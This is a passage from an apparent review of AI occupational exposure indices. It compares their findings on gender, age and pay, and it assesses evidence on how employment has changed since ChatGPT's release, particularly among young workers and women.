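The table compares the main indices. The gender, age and pay columns show which group is more exposed, and a dash marks a missing comparison.

| Index | Technology | Source of the scores | Usual statistic | Gender | Age | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Machine learning and mobile robots | Experts' labels for 70 occupations | Share of jobs above 0.7 | – | Teenagers, in a later OECD version | Low |
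| Sartor and colleagues | Robots | A language model's ratings of abilities | Score in standard deviations | Men's jobs | – | Low |
| Webb | AI in patents of the 2010s | Patent wording | Average in standard deviations | Men | 25 to 64 | High, with a peak near the 90th percentile |
| Felten and colleagues (AIOE) | Ten AI applications | Crowd workers' ratings of abilities | Average score | Little difference (OECD), mostly women (IMF) | Prime-age workers | High |
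| Eloundou and colleagues | Language models and software built on them | People or GPT-4 rating tasks | Share of workers above 0.5 | Women | – | High, plus some office jobs |
| ILO | Generative AI | A language model and experts rating tasks | Share of jobs in the top band | Women | – | Clerks in the top band |
| *Nine Raters, One Index* | Generative AI | Nine language models | Average percentile | No difference | 30 to 59 | Professionals and managers |
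| Anthropic | Claude | Usage records and GPT-4's ratings | Most exposed quarter against workers at zero | Women | Older workers | High |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Bing Copilot | Usage records | Ranking of occupations | – | – | Weak link |

The AI exposure indices agree more about pay than about gender. But two indices can both give high scores to well-paid jobs and still differ on which well-paid jobs score high.

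### How far the indices agree about occupations

Across 773 occupations, Rai found that Webb's patent scores were almost uncorrelated with the AIOE (0.03) and with GPT-4's task ratings (−0.03). The AIOE and GPT-4's ratings, however, correlate at 0.86.

That figure overstates how much the two confirm each other. Yu points out that they are not independent, because both use O\*NET's descriptions of work. Both also vary with whether work is cognitive or manual. GPT-4's ratings correlate at 0.70 with Rai's index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with the manual one, while Webb's scores correlate at only 0.13 with cognitive ability.

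Yu found that jobs with more hazards, dirt and repetition have lower exposure on both the AIOE and GPT-4's ratings. After Yu controlled for physical demands, required preparation and wages, this link remained for the AIOE but was no longer distinguishable from zero for GPT-4's ratings. These controls therefore do not fully explain why the AIOE, which is based on abilities, gives such jobs low scores.

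A comparison by Sartor and colleagues comes closer to an outside check. It uses evaluations by Mertens and colleagues, in which workers with relevant experience judged whether language models' answers to O\*NET tasks were good enough to use. By this measure, the share of tasks that models can complete ranges from 12% in construction to 52% in computing. The resulting ranking of 22 job families correlates at 0.91 with the language-model version of the AIOE.

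However, most of the spread comes from an earlier step, in which a language model selected the tasks where AI could cut the time needed by at least 10%. The share of answers that workers accepted varies much less, from 50% to 69%. The workers' judgments therefore add less to the ranking than the correlation suggests.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compared seven measures, including a new one based on Claude and ChatGPT records. The older measures (Frey and Osborne's probabilities, Webb's scores and a 2018 index of "suitability for machine learning" by Brynjolfsson and colleagues) hardly match one another or the newer ones. A job can still score high on very different indices. Telemarketers, for example, rank in the top two in both Frey and Osborne's list and GPT-4's ratings of how fully AI could automate each job, although the two sets of scores are uncorrelated.

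### What averaging several indices does

Some researchers respond to the disagreement by combining indices. For example, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean. Data entry keyers have the highest average, 0.76, followed by atmospheric and space scientists at 0.75. The keyers top Frey and Osborne's list and the ILO's 2023 index, while the scientists are near the top of Webb's. These nearly equal averages don't show which of the two jobs AI affects more.

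Adhikari describes a different method used by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. The Lab's composite weights six measures to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. Four are task-level scores for generative AI, two from each of two studies, and the other two are the AIOE and Microsoft's applicability score. The composite leaves out Webb's index, which would have received a much smaller weight than the rest.

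This method gives little weight to any index that is unrelated to the others, whether that index is wrong or measures a different technology, so Webb's exclusion is not evidence against his scores. The composite is a reasonable summary of exposure to generative AI, but presenting it as a consensus of independent indices on AI in general would be misleading.

The averages are more useful for broad groups of jobs. Business and finance, computing, sales and office support have the highest average exposure in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* finds the highest average in routine office work and the lowest in manual work, and leaving out Frey and Osborne's scores hardly changes this. For research on employment, the think tank EIG (2025) ran its analyses separately with each of five measures from four papers instead of averaging them,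 so readers can see whether a result depends on the measure.

### Gender: which jobs reverse the gap

The gender-gap formula can be applied to real jobs using published scores. The table compares the Webb AI scores that Muro and colleagues published with the scores that Sartor and colleagues calculated for the language-model version of the AIOE. The first column of figures shows the percentage of employed women who work in each job family minus the percentage of employed men who do. It combines women's shares from Muro and colleagues with employment counts from Sartor and colleagues.

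| Job family | Women's share minus men's (points) | Webb's AI score | Language-model score | Part in the change of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office support (secretaries, bookkeepers) | +12.7 | −0.34 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Education (teachers) | +4.7 | −0.37 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners (nurses, laboratory technicians) | +7.1 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Management | −2.1 | 0.25 | 1.01 | −0.02 |
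| Architecture and engineering | −2.7 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Production (machine operators) | −4.7 | 0.84 | −0.80 | 0.08 |
| Transport and material moving | −8.9 | 0.38 | −0.73 | 0.10 |
| Construction and extraction | −9.1 | 0.39 | −1.33 | 0.16 |

Together these families move the gap by about 0.5 standard deviations towards women, which is more than enough to reverse men's lead of 0.28 in Webb's index unless the remaining families offset the shift.

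Women become the more exposed group mainly because exposure scores fall for builders, drivers and machine operators. These three manual job families contribute about 0.33 to the change, while higher scores for office work and teaching contribute 0.20. Different zero points don't explain the result, since the average worker scores about 0.1 on both scales.

Engineers contribute little to the reversal because their score is nearly the same in both indices. The figure for healthcare practitioners covers occupations whose scores vary more. Clinical laboratory technicians, for example, are near the top of Webb's ranking, but they are grouped with nurses and many other occupations.

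These are rough estimates. The employment counts are several years newer than the women's shares, some occupations are missing, and job families can hide strong gender segregation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, quotes official US figures in which women are about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners but only 29% of janitors. Both occupations are in the same job family, so combining them makes cleaning look mixed.

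The ILO's counts of occupations show the same pattern for generative AI. According to the news site 7news, 29% of female-dominated occupations and 28% of those with a mixed workforce are exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones.

Teaching shows why the AIOE and the task ratings can differ on gender even though they correlate closely. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer*, 74% of teachers are women. Elementary school teachers score about as high as computer programmers in the language-model version of the AIOE, but in GPT-4's ratings AI could save substantial time in only about a third of their tasks. Switching from abilities to tasks therefore lowers women's exposure in teaching. Women can be much more exposed than men in the task ratings only if clerical work outweighs this effect.

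Webb's 2019 draft and the Brookings averages both show men as more exposed than women, but his results are sometimes reported the other way round. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, for example, cite him among the studies in which women are likely to be more affected. They also describe office support as notably exposed in his index, whereas Brookings puts it below average. Their chart gives every occupation in a family equal weight, so a few small office occupations with high scores may explain the difference.

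The direction of the gap also depends on the country, even under a single index, because women and men hold different jobs in different places. *The Jagged Global Economy* finds women more exposed in most of 138 countries. Men are more exposed by the largest margins where women's employment is still concentrated in agriculture and other less exposed work.

Two European studies reach different results for generative AI. Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, found that women were overrepresented in the more affected occupations in Swedish administrative data. In Germany, Sondergeld, Wrohlich and Redelings (2026), in *AI transformation potential impacts both men and women in the labor market*, found no clear correlation between an occupation's potential for change through AI and its share of women.

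DIW Berlin, which published the German study, explains that AI will have little impact on either childcare or construction, and that most jobs with high potential have a fairly balanced workforce. The two findings can both be correct, because the correlation across occupations may be close to zero when strongly female and strongly male jobs both score low, even if more women than men work in the exposed, more balanced jobs.

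### Age: why the scores lean towards mid-career workers

An index that gives each occupation one score can show differences by age only because people of different ages hold different jobs. Many workers under 25 prepare food, serve customers or do other hands-on work with low AI exposure scores. Management and specialist jobs score higher, and their workers are older because these jobs require a degree or years of experience.

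In both the Brookings averages and *Nine Raters, One Index*, the main age difference in exposure is between the youngest workers and those settled in their careers. A study by Nurski and Ruer, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, finds that workers aged 25 to 44 are the most likely to be exposed. These results offer little evidence that exposure keeps rising towards retirement.

None of these comparisons can separate a trainee from a senior colleague in the same occupation. If $s_{aj}$ is the share of age group $a$ who work in occupation $j$, and $d_{ja}$ is the amount by which their own tasks are more exposed than the occupation's score $x_j$, the group's true exposure is

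$$E^*_a=\sum_j s_{aj}\,x_j+\sum_j s_{aj}\,d_{ja}.$$

Most published figures include only the first sum. The second sum may be large in professions where junior staff draft and check documents while senior staff meet clients.

Suppose that 10 of 100 workers in their twenties and 20 of 100 workers in their fifties are lawyers, and that everyone else's job has an exposure score of 0.2. The younger lawyers' tasks score 0.8 and the older lawyers' tasks score 0.2, so the average for the occupation is 0.4. An index that gives every lawyer 0.4 makes the older group look more exposed, with an average of 0.24 against 0.22 for the younger group. If the index scored each lawyer's own tasks, it would show that the younger group is more exposed, with an average of 0.26 against 0.20.

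*Nine Raters, One Index* partly avoids this problem because it weights activities by how important each worker rated them in their own job. It found no clear age gap within occupations, but its 44 activities are broad. A trainee who reads contracts to find errors and a partner who reads them to plan a negotiation may both say that reading long documents is essential, and the index would then treat this part of their work as equally exposed. The lack of a clear age gap is therefore weak evidence that juniors and seniors face the same exposure.

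### Pay: the same direction, different peaks

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated how closely each index follows the median pay of occupations. They used the logarithm of pay.

| Index | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 | −0.07 |
| Septiandri and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Webb | 0.27 |
| ILO, 2023 version | 0.28 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |
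| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 |

The correlation between exposure and pay changes sign between Frey and Osborne's index, which treated creative and social skills as barriers to automation, and later AI indices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' rubric gave lower scores to high-stakes tasks, which may explain why their index shows almost no link with pay. The later indices have weaker versions of these assumptions or none at all.

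The positive correlations are moderate. Even at the highest, 0.54, pay accounts for less than a third of the variation in exposure. The AIOE has the strongest link, probably because employers tend to pay more for the verbal and analytical abilities that raise its scores than for the physical abilities that lower them.

The positive signs also conceal how little Webb's index and the AIOE agree about individual jobs. If their common link with pay were the only thing that connected them, their correlation would be 0.27 × 0.54, or about 0.15. Rai's figure is 0.03. The correlation among jobs with the same pay is therefore

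$$\frac{0.03-0.27\times 0.54}{\sqrt{(1-0.27^2)(1-0.54^2)}}\approx -0.14.$$

The exact value is uncertain because the inputs come from two studies with slightly different samples. But it suggests that, among occupations with similar pay, those that score high in one index score, if anything, slightly lower in the other. Among well-paid workers, Webb's index gives higher scores to engineers and laboratory scientists, while the AIOE gives higher scores to lawyers, teachers and financial specialists.

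The indices also differ on where exposure peaks. Webb's scores fall at the very top of the pay scale, where chief executives are, but in the language-model version of the AIOE, chief executives score well above most other jobs. The 2023 task ratings dip slightly for jobs that need the most preparation. In the five-index average from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, exposure peaks in bachelor's-level jobs, and the best-paid occupations, mostly doctors and chief executives, have close to median exposure.

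Exposure is especially uncertain for lawyers. Legal work ranks second among the 22 job families in the language-model version of the AIOE, and Mouchel and colleagues found that adding context and calibration moved exposure further towards legal, financial and analytical jobs. But legal work ranks only tenth in the evaluations by Mertens and colleagues. Language models looked useful for 85% of legal tasks, but workers accepted just under half of the answers, the lowest rate of any family. The tests pool results from 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, so they understate what current models can do. The results still suggest that indices based on abilities may overstate the exposure of work in which small errors make an answer unusable.

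Clerical work complicates the pay pattern for women because it is highly exposed in most generative AI indices but pays less than the median. An invented workforce illustrates this. Of 100 women, 30 are clerks earning $40,000, 40 are carers earning $30,000 and 30 are professionals earning $80,000. Of 100 men, 10 are clerks, 60 are manual workers earning $45,000 and 30 are professionals. Clerks and professionals have an exposure score of 0.5, and everyone else has a score of 0.1.

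Average exposure rises with pay for both women and men, but less steeply for women. Among people who earn less than $50,000, it is 0.27 for women and 0.16 for men. Among those who earn more, it is 0.5 for both. Three-quarters of the exposed workers on low pay are women. Saying that AI mainly affects high earners would be true of this workforce on average, but it would leave these women out.

### Technology, judgment or summary

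The indices may disagree because they cover different technologies, use different sources of judgment, or summarise their scores differently. Brookings changed all three between 2019 and 2024, so comparisons where only one differs are more informative.

Sartor and colleagues used nearly the same formula for robots that Felten and colleagues had used for AI, and the ranking of job families almost reversed. Exposure also differs between kinds of AI. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Nurski and Ruer found that women are most exposed to language modelling, less to AI in general and least to image generation, while men show the opposite order. These categories match versions of Felten and colleagues' index, so the result is probably due to the change of technology alone. It supports the view that women's exposure rises when "AI" means software that handles text.

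Webb also changed only the technology between his three rankings, but men were more exposed than women in all of them, so their higher exposure in the AI ranking may come partly from his use of patents. The shift to language models is still the most convincing explanation for the reversal on gender, because it accounts for both the lower scores of manual jobs and the higher scores of office jobs. The change from patents to ratings probably made the reversal larger.

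Judgment matters more in comparisons among office and professional jobs. GPT-4's ratings and the ILO's 2023 index both concern generative AI and rely on a language model, but the correlation with pay is 0.42 for GPT-4's ratings and 0.28 for the ILO's index. The five most exposed occupations in the ILO's index are all clerical or similar jobs, such as typists and billing clerks, while the top five in GPT-4's ratings include survey researchers, translators and writers. GPT-4's ratings are based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes, and the ILO's index is based on whether it could perform the task.

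According to Northwestern University, researchers who compared GPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Claude suggest that disagreement between the models may reflect uncertainty about what exposure means, since partial automation, higher productivity and job loss are separate questions.

The choice of summary statistic mostly changes the size of a gap, but it can also make equal groups look unequal. In *Threat or opportunity?*, Elass and Profeta cite Lane's OECD paper as showing that men make up 57% of the workforce exposed to AI, and conclude that women more often work in less affected jobs. The OECD's brief based on the same paper describes average exposure as roughly equal for men and women.

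Men's share of exposed workers depends partly on their share of all jobs. If men held 55% of all jobs, a 57% share of exposed workers would mean that an employed man was only about 8% more likely than an employed woman to be exposed. If men held 57% of all jobs, employed men and women would be equally likely to be exposed.

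## Whose employment has changed, and whether exposure predicted it

Most AI indices give high scores to well-paid office and professional work, and several rate workers under 25 as less exposed than mid-career workers. Yet the clearest fall in employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 has been among people in their early twenties. Unemployment figures for all ages show almost no effect, and studies of women and men disagree.

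### Why exposure does not determine the direction of the effect

Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service, and the price halves too. Let $e$ be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Sales then grow to $2^e$ times their old level, and employment changes to

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0}=\frac{1}{2}\times 2^{e}=2^{e-1}$$

times its old level. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls to 0.71 of what it was. At 1 it stays the same, and at 1.5 it rises to 1.41. The occupation's exposure score is identical in all three cases.

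The price halves only if labour is the whole cost and firms pass on the full saving. If pay for this work makes up 60% of the price, halving the labour lowers the price by only 30%, and employment becomes $0.5\times 0.7^{-e}$ of its old level. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment falls to 85% of its old level instead of rising. It rises only if the elasticity exceeds about 1.9.

AI that helps workers can still reduce the number employed. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15%. If the number of customers' questions stayed the same, 87 agents could do the work of 100. The review also cites a study in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over two years, although growing firms may be more likely to buy AI.

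Some workers can lose from AI even when their occupation keeps all its jobs. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models occupations as bundles of tasks that each worker must perform. When AI takes over one task, workers spend more time on the others. People who were especially good at the automated task lose their advantage, while people who were better at the remaining tasks gain.

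As a simplified example, suppose an office job is 60% processing records and 40% dealing with customers, and pay follows a worker's average skill over the working day. One clerk has a skill of 1.4 with records and 0.8 with customers, for an average of 1.16. A colleague with the two skill levels reversed averages 1.04. An exposure index gives both clerks the same score, but if AI takes over the records, the first clerk's average falls by 31% to 0.8 and the colleague's rises by 35% to 1.4.

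Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from a long-running US survey, grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and used the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to decide which categories language models would automate. In their projections, office workers who specialise in processing information move to other occupations and earn less, while those who are better at coordination and customer contact stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into office jobs they previously lacked the skills for. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people do the work. The model assumes that the prices of what occupations produce stay fixed, so it leaves out the demand effect in the first example.

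Historical data also show that effects differ within occupations. Kogan and colleagues had GPT-4 sort tasks into routine and non-routine, then measured how closely each kind matched the text of breakthrough patents. They call a technology labour-saving if it resembles an occupation's routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones. They followed the earnings of individual workers from 1978 to 2016, including those who changed employer or occupation.

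Labour-saving technologies lowered the earnings of exposed workers at all ages and pay levels, in both factories and offices. More than half of the average loss came from a higher risk of losing a job and moving to a much worse-paid one. Labour-augmenting technologies raised employment and the earnings of new entrants, but slightly lowered the earnings of people already in the job. These losses fell mainly on older and better-paid workers, probably because the new tools made some of their skills obsolete. The well-paid older workers at the top of Webb's ranking could therefore lose earnings even if AI mainly makes their occupations more productive.

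### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment since ChatGPT's release suggests a different age pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They kept full-time workers with a known job title at firms that had records for every month from January 2021 to September 2025, leaving 3.5 to 5 million people a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. The national Current Population Survey covers only about 50,000 employed people of all ages.

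"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of their tasks, and repeats the analysis using records of Claude use. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%. Employment of software developers in the youngest group fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Among health aides, who have low exposure, employment grew faster for the youngest group than for older groups.

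Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm and month, because firms that stopped hiring when interest rates rose could have happened to employ many young people in exposed jobs. Employment of the youngest group still fell by 16% in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. The estimates for older groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

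The newest figures run to June 2026. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%, up from 15% in the data for July 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, which gives

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}=0.19.$$

The 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, not the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed flat, the same fall in the more exposed ones would have produced a gap of 11%. The 16% in the earlier version comes from the comparison within firms, so it isn't an earlier estimate of the same measure.

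The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks over to Claude. Employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, where people mostly use it to learn, check or improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can reproduce codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Experience may protect people less in jobs where few workers have degrees. In those jobs, employment in more and less exposed occupations diverged for workers up to the age of 40.

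Critics doubt that AI could have affected employment so quickly. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, points out that almost half of the total change had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. According to SIEPR, this paper and another find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates rose in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. SIEPR also notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline became notable only in 2024, when AI was more capable and more firms used it.

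In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell much more in exposed jobs. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they control for remote work or exclude technology firms. But the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap shrinks with controls for education and that some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The estimates within firms still have the same direction but now depend more on the exact method. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, particularly since 2024, but these data cannot show how large that part is.

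Studies of new graduates also have mixed results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for those with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Both findings can be true, because losses in a few subjects may hardly affect the average for all graduates, and someone who takes a worse-paid job in another sector is not unemployed.

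### Why the totals hardly move

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) looked for effects on workers of all ages. It divided occupations into five groups by their AIOE scores and followed each group in the Current Population Survey. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers did not leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations more often than before.

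SIEPR extended the unemployment figures to 2026 and found that unemployment had risen 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed. The most exposed workers no longer have a clear advantage, whereas in early 2025 their unemployment had risen 0.64 points less than that of the least exposed. The change could be an early effect of AI or a slowdown in office hiring for other reasons.

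The Budget Lab at Yale examined the mix of occupations, because the share of people in highly exposed jobs should shrink if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by researchers who worked on the analysis, reports that the shares in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no relationship between employment or unemployment and measures of exposure, automation or augmentation. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a later update reached the same conclusion.

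These results are compatible with the payroll data because young workers are a small part of the total. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in exposed occupations, and their employment falls by 11% while everyone else's rises by 7%, total employment in these occupations still grows by 5.6%. The loss can also be absent from unemployment figures, because the survey assigns unemployed people to their most recent occupation, so a graduate who never found a first job does not count as unemployed in any exposure group. EIG looked at young workers and recent graduates separately and found unemployment rising slowly whether their occupations were exposed or not.

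SIEPR summarises a large Danish study that linked workers' adoption of AI, rather than their exposure to it, to data on their firms. The study found that AI changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found minimal effects on entry-level earnings and hours. Because the Danish research measured adoption directly, errors in an exposure index cannot explain its results, but differences in labour market institutions or statistical method might.

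At least one analysis of the Current Population Survey, however, has found a link between AI exposure and employment. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) asked language models what percentage of each task AI could do at five stages of its development, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to agents that complete work independently. They then compared the rise in each occupation's exposure with changes in the survey between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Higher exposure went with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours, especially among people under 30 and over 50. The survey isn't designed to represent single occupations, so Dominski and Lee left out those with few respondents. Their result still shows that whether researchers find an effect depends partly on how they measure exposure and which periods they compare.

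### How the young can lose when older workers are more exposed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have mainly reduced hiring, with little increase in the number of people leaving their jobs. This affects the young first. For example, an exposed occupation might employ 100 people, 20 of them aged 22 to 25 and 80 older. If each year employers hire five people aged 22, five workers turn 26, and five older workers retire, both groups stay the same size. If hiring stopped, after a year the younger group would fall to 15 while the older group would still number 80.

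Now employers hire only three people a year. After two years, the young group has shrunk by 20%, from 20 to 16, while the older group still has 80 members. No employer has dismissed anyone. Older workers hold a larger share of the exposed jobs than before, so an index would make them look even more exposed. If hiring stays low, the older group will also shrink eventually, as smaller cohorts reach the age of 26.

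An age group's employment change depends on both its exposure and its response to exposure. As a rough approximation,

$$\Delta_a\approx\beta_a\,\bar{x}_a,$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the average exposure of age group $a$ and $\beta_a$ is the change in its employment that goes with one more unit of exposure. If older workers average 0.4 but have a $\beta$ of zero, their employment does not change. If young workers average only 0.3 but have a $\beta$ of −20%, theirs falls by 6%. An exposure index measures only $\bar{x}_a$, so it can predict which age group loses most only if all groups respond alike.

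The studies also use different age groups. Brookings' figures for people under 25 include teenagers, many of whom work in kitchens and shops. The payroll data cover full-time workers aged 22 to 25, who more often have office jobs, so the average exposure of these workers is probably well above that of everyone under 25.

### Women and men

A gender gap in employment can arise in the same two ways. Women's jobs may be more exposed than men's, or the same exposure may affect women's employment differently. The payroll data mainly support the first explanation. In the data, 43.8% of women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32.4% of men (Lichtenberg 2026, *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*). The table gives yearly employment growth since late 2022 for people aged 22 to 25.

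| Occupations | Women | Men | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 |

Young women's employment grew more slowly than young men's in both the most and the least exposed jobs, and the gap was only slightly wider in the most exposed ones. The researchers therefore attribute gender differences in how employment relates to exposure mainly to women and men holding different occupations.

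Pew Research Center found a much larger difference in the response to exposure. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compared average employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew used O\*NET to score 480 occupations by how far generative AI could perform or assist with their important tasks. The scores run from 0 for the least exposed occupation to 3.5. The news report *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026) gives scores of 0.70 for construction labourers, 1.14 for home health aides, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.20 for financial managers.

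Pew compared men's and women's employment growth within the same occupation, then tested whether the gap widened with exposure. The table shows the change in employment associated with each additional point of exposure.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| High school or less | 8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | 3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.8% | 0.7% |

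These effects compound along the scale. In Pew's model, men's employment fell by 4.9% in the least exposed occupation and grew by 17.8% at the top of the scale, 3.5 points higher ($0.951\times 1.063^{3.5}\approx 1.178$). For women, the change was close to zero at both ends. Employment in the most exposed occupations grew overall, so Pew's result does not show that AI is reducing the number of exposed jobs.

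The figure for all women, 0.2%, is higher than a typical average of −9.5%, −6.0% and 0.7%. Growth in the number of graduates could explain this. Suppose an exposed occupation employs 40 women without degrees and 60 with degrees, while a less exposed one employs 90 without and 10 with. The number of graduates rises by 10% in both. The number of non-graduates falls by 10% in the exposed occupation and stays the same in the other. Total employment of women then grows by 2% in the exposed occupation and 1% in the other, even though exposure makes no difference for graduates and is associated with a loss for non-graduates.

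Some of the fall among women without degrees may therefore come from employers replacing retiring secretaries with graduates. That would still reduce opportunities for women without degrees, but AI need not be the cause.

The gains among men without a degree also start from a small base. In an occupation with 90 women and 10 men, two more men raise men's employment by 20%, while two more women raise women's by about 2%. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, notes that most men without degrees work in less exposed jobs such as lorry driving and construction, so few of them benefit. The headline is misleading, however, because Pew measured the gap within occupations, so the gap would remain even if women and men held the same jobs in the same proportions.

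Pew does not claim that AI caused the differences. Its baseline ends almost three years before ChatGPT's release, so part of the gap may have opened during the pandemic. The payroll data start later and cover only young full-time workers, which may explain why the gap in those data barely widens with exposure. Dominski and Lee used the same national survey as Pew but compared shorter, more recent periods, and they found larger losses among men. The evidence on women's employment is therefore much less settled than the evidence on young workers.

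Gardberg and colleagues used the language-model version of the AIOE and 2021 wage data to simulate how AI might affect the gender wage gap in Sweden. Women's average exposure was 0.548, 22% higher than men's 0.448. Controlling for education, industry, employer and other characteristics reduced the exposure gap from 10 percentage points to less than four.

Women earned 8.7% less than men, although they more often worked in exposed jobs, which paid better on average. In the main simulation, AI changes wages by 3% a year for five years. The gender gap narrows by almost a fifth if wages rise in all occupations and widens by about as much if they all fall. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A 3% annual rise compounds to about 16% over five years. If wages rise in proportion to exposure, women gain about 0.10 × 16%, or 1.6 percentage points, more than men, which is 18% of the original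 gap.

In most of the simulation's scenarios, even modest wage losses in a small share of occupations widen the gender pay gap. But the simulation assumes that nobody changes occupation, and its wage effect is assumed rather than estimated. Its main result is that the same exposure can raise or lower women's pay relative to men's, depending on whether AI raises or lowers wages in exposed jobs.

### Which findings survive a change of index

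The lack of a large effect on overall unemployment is fairly robust. EIG repeated its analysis with the AIOE, Webb's patent scores, both the human and GPT-4 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and ratings by an earlier OpenAI model, and found broadly similar trends. Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points relative to everyone else under the two sets of ratings by language models, and showed no such difference under the other three indices. Webb's index and the AIOE are almost uncorrelated, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between two similar indices.

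The gap among young workers also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues use other exposure measures. The two main measures in their 2025 version, GPT-4's ratings and Claude use, both concern language models, so the result doesn't show whether industrial AI has the same effect. In Yin and Ogut's national survey data, the estimates for workers under 25 had opposite signs under Anthropic's index and Copilot's. The finding is therefore strongest for full-time workers in the payroll data and less certain for young people in general.

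Results by gender are the least stable. Yin and Ogut's estimate for women also changed sign depending on the usage data, and Yin and colleagues' county estimates changed sign depending on the rater. The result of the Swedish simulation depends on the index too. Men are more exposed than women in Webb's scores, so if the Swedish workforce followed the same pattern, higher wages in exposed jobs would widen the gender gap instead of narrowing it.

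## How policy conclusions depend on the index chosen

A government that wants to help workers before they lose their jobs to AI can use an exposure index to identify them. The index doesn't measure how badly losing the job would hurt each person. A lawyer and a legal secretary may both score high, but the lawyer usually has more savings and more job options. Some researchers therefore add a second score for adaptive capacity, a worker's ability to cope with losing a job.

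### Exposure combined with the capacity to adapt

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, calculated such a score for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. It has four parts: the typical worker's savings (excluding homes, businesses and vehicles), how well the occupation's skills transfer to other jobs, how dense the local labour markets are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. They standardised each part and took the mean, counting age as a disadvantage:

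$$\bar z_j=\frac{z_j^{\text{savings}}+z_j^{\text{skills}}+z_j^{\text{density}}-z_j^{55+}}{4}.$$

The final score is the occupation's percentile in the workforce, so a score of 75 means more capacity than 75% of workers have. Because the parts are weighted equally, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. For example, if an occupation's savings and its share of older workers are both 1.2 standard deviations below average, the younger workforce fully offsets the low savings.

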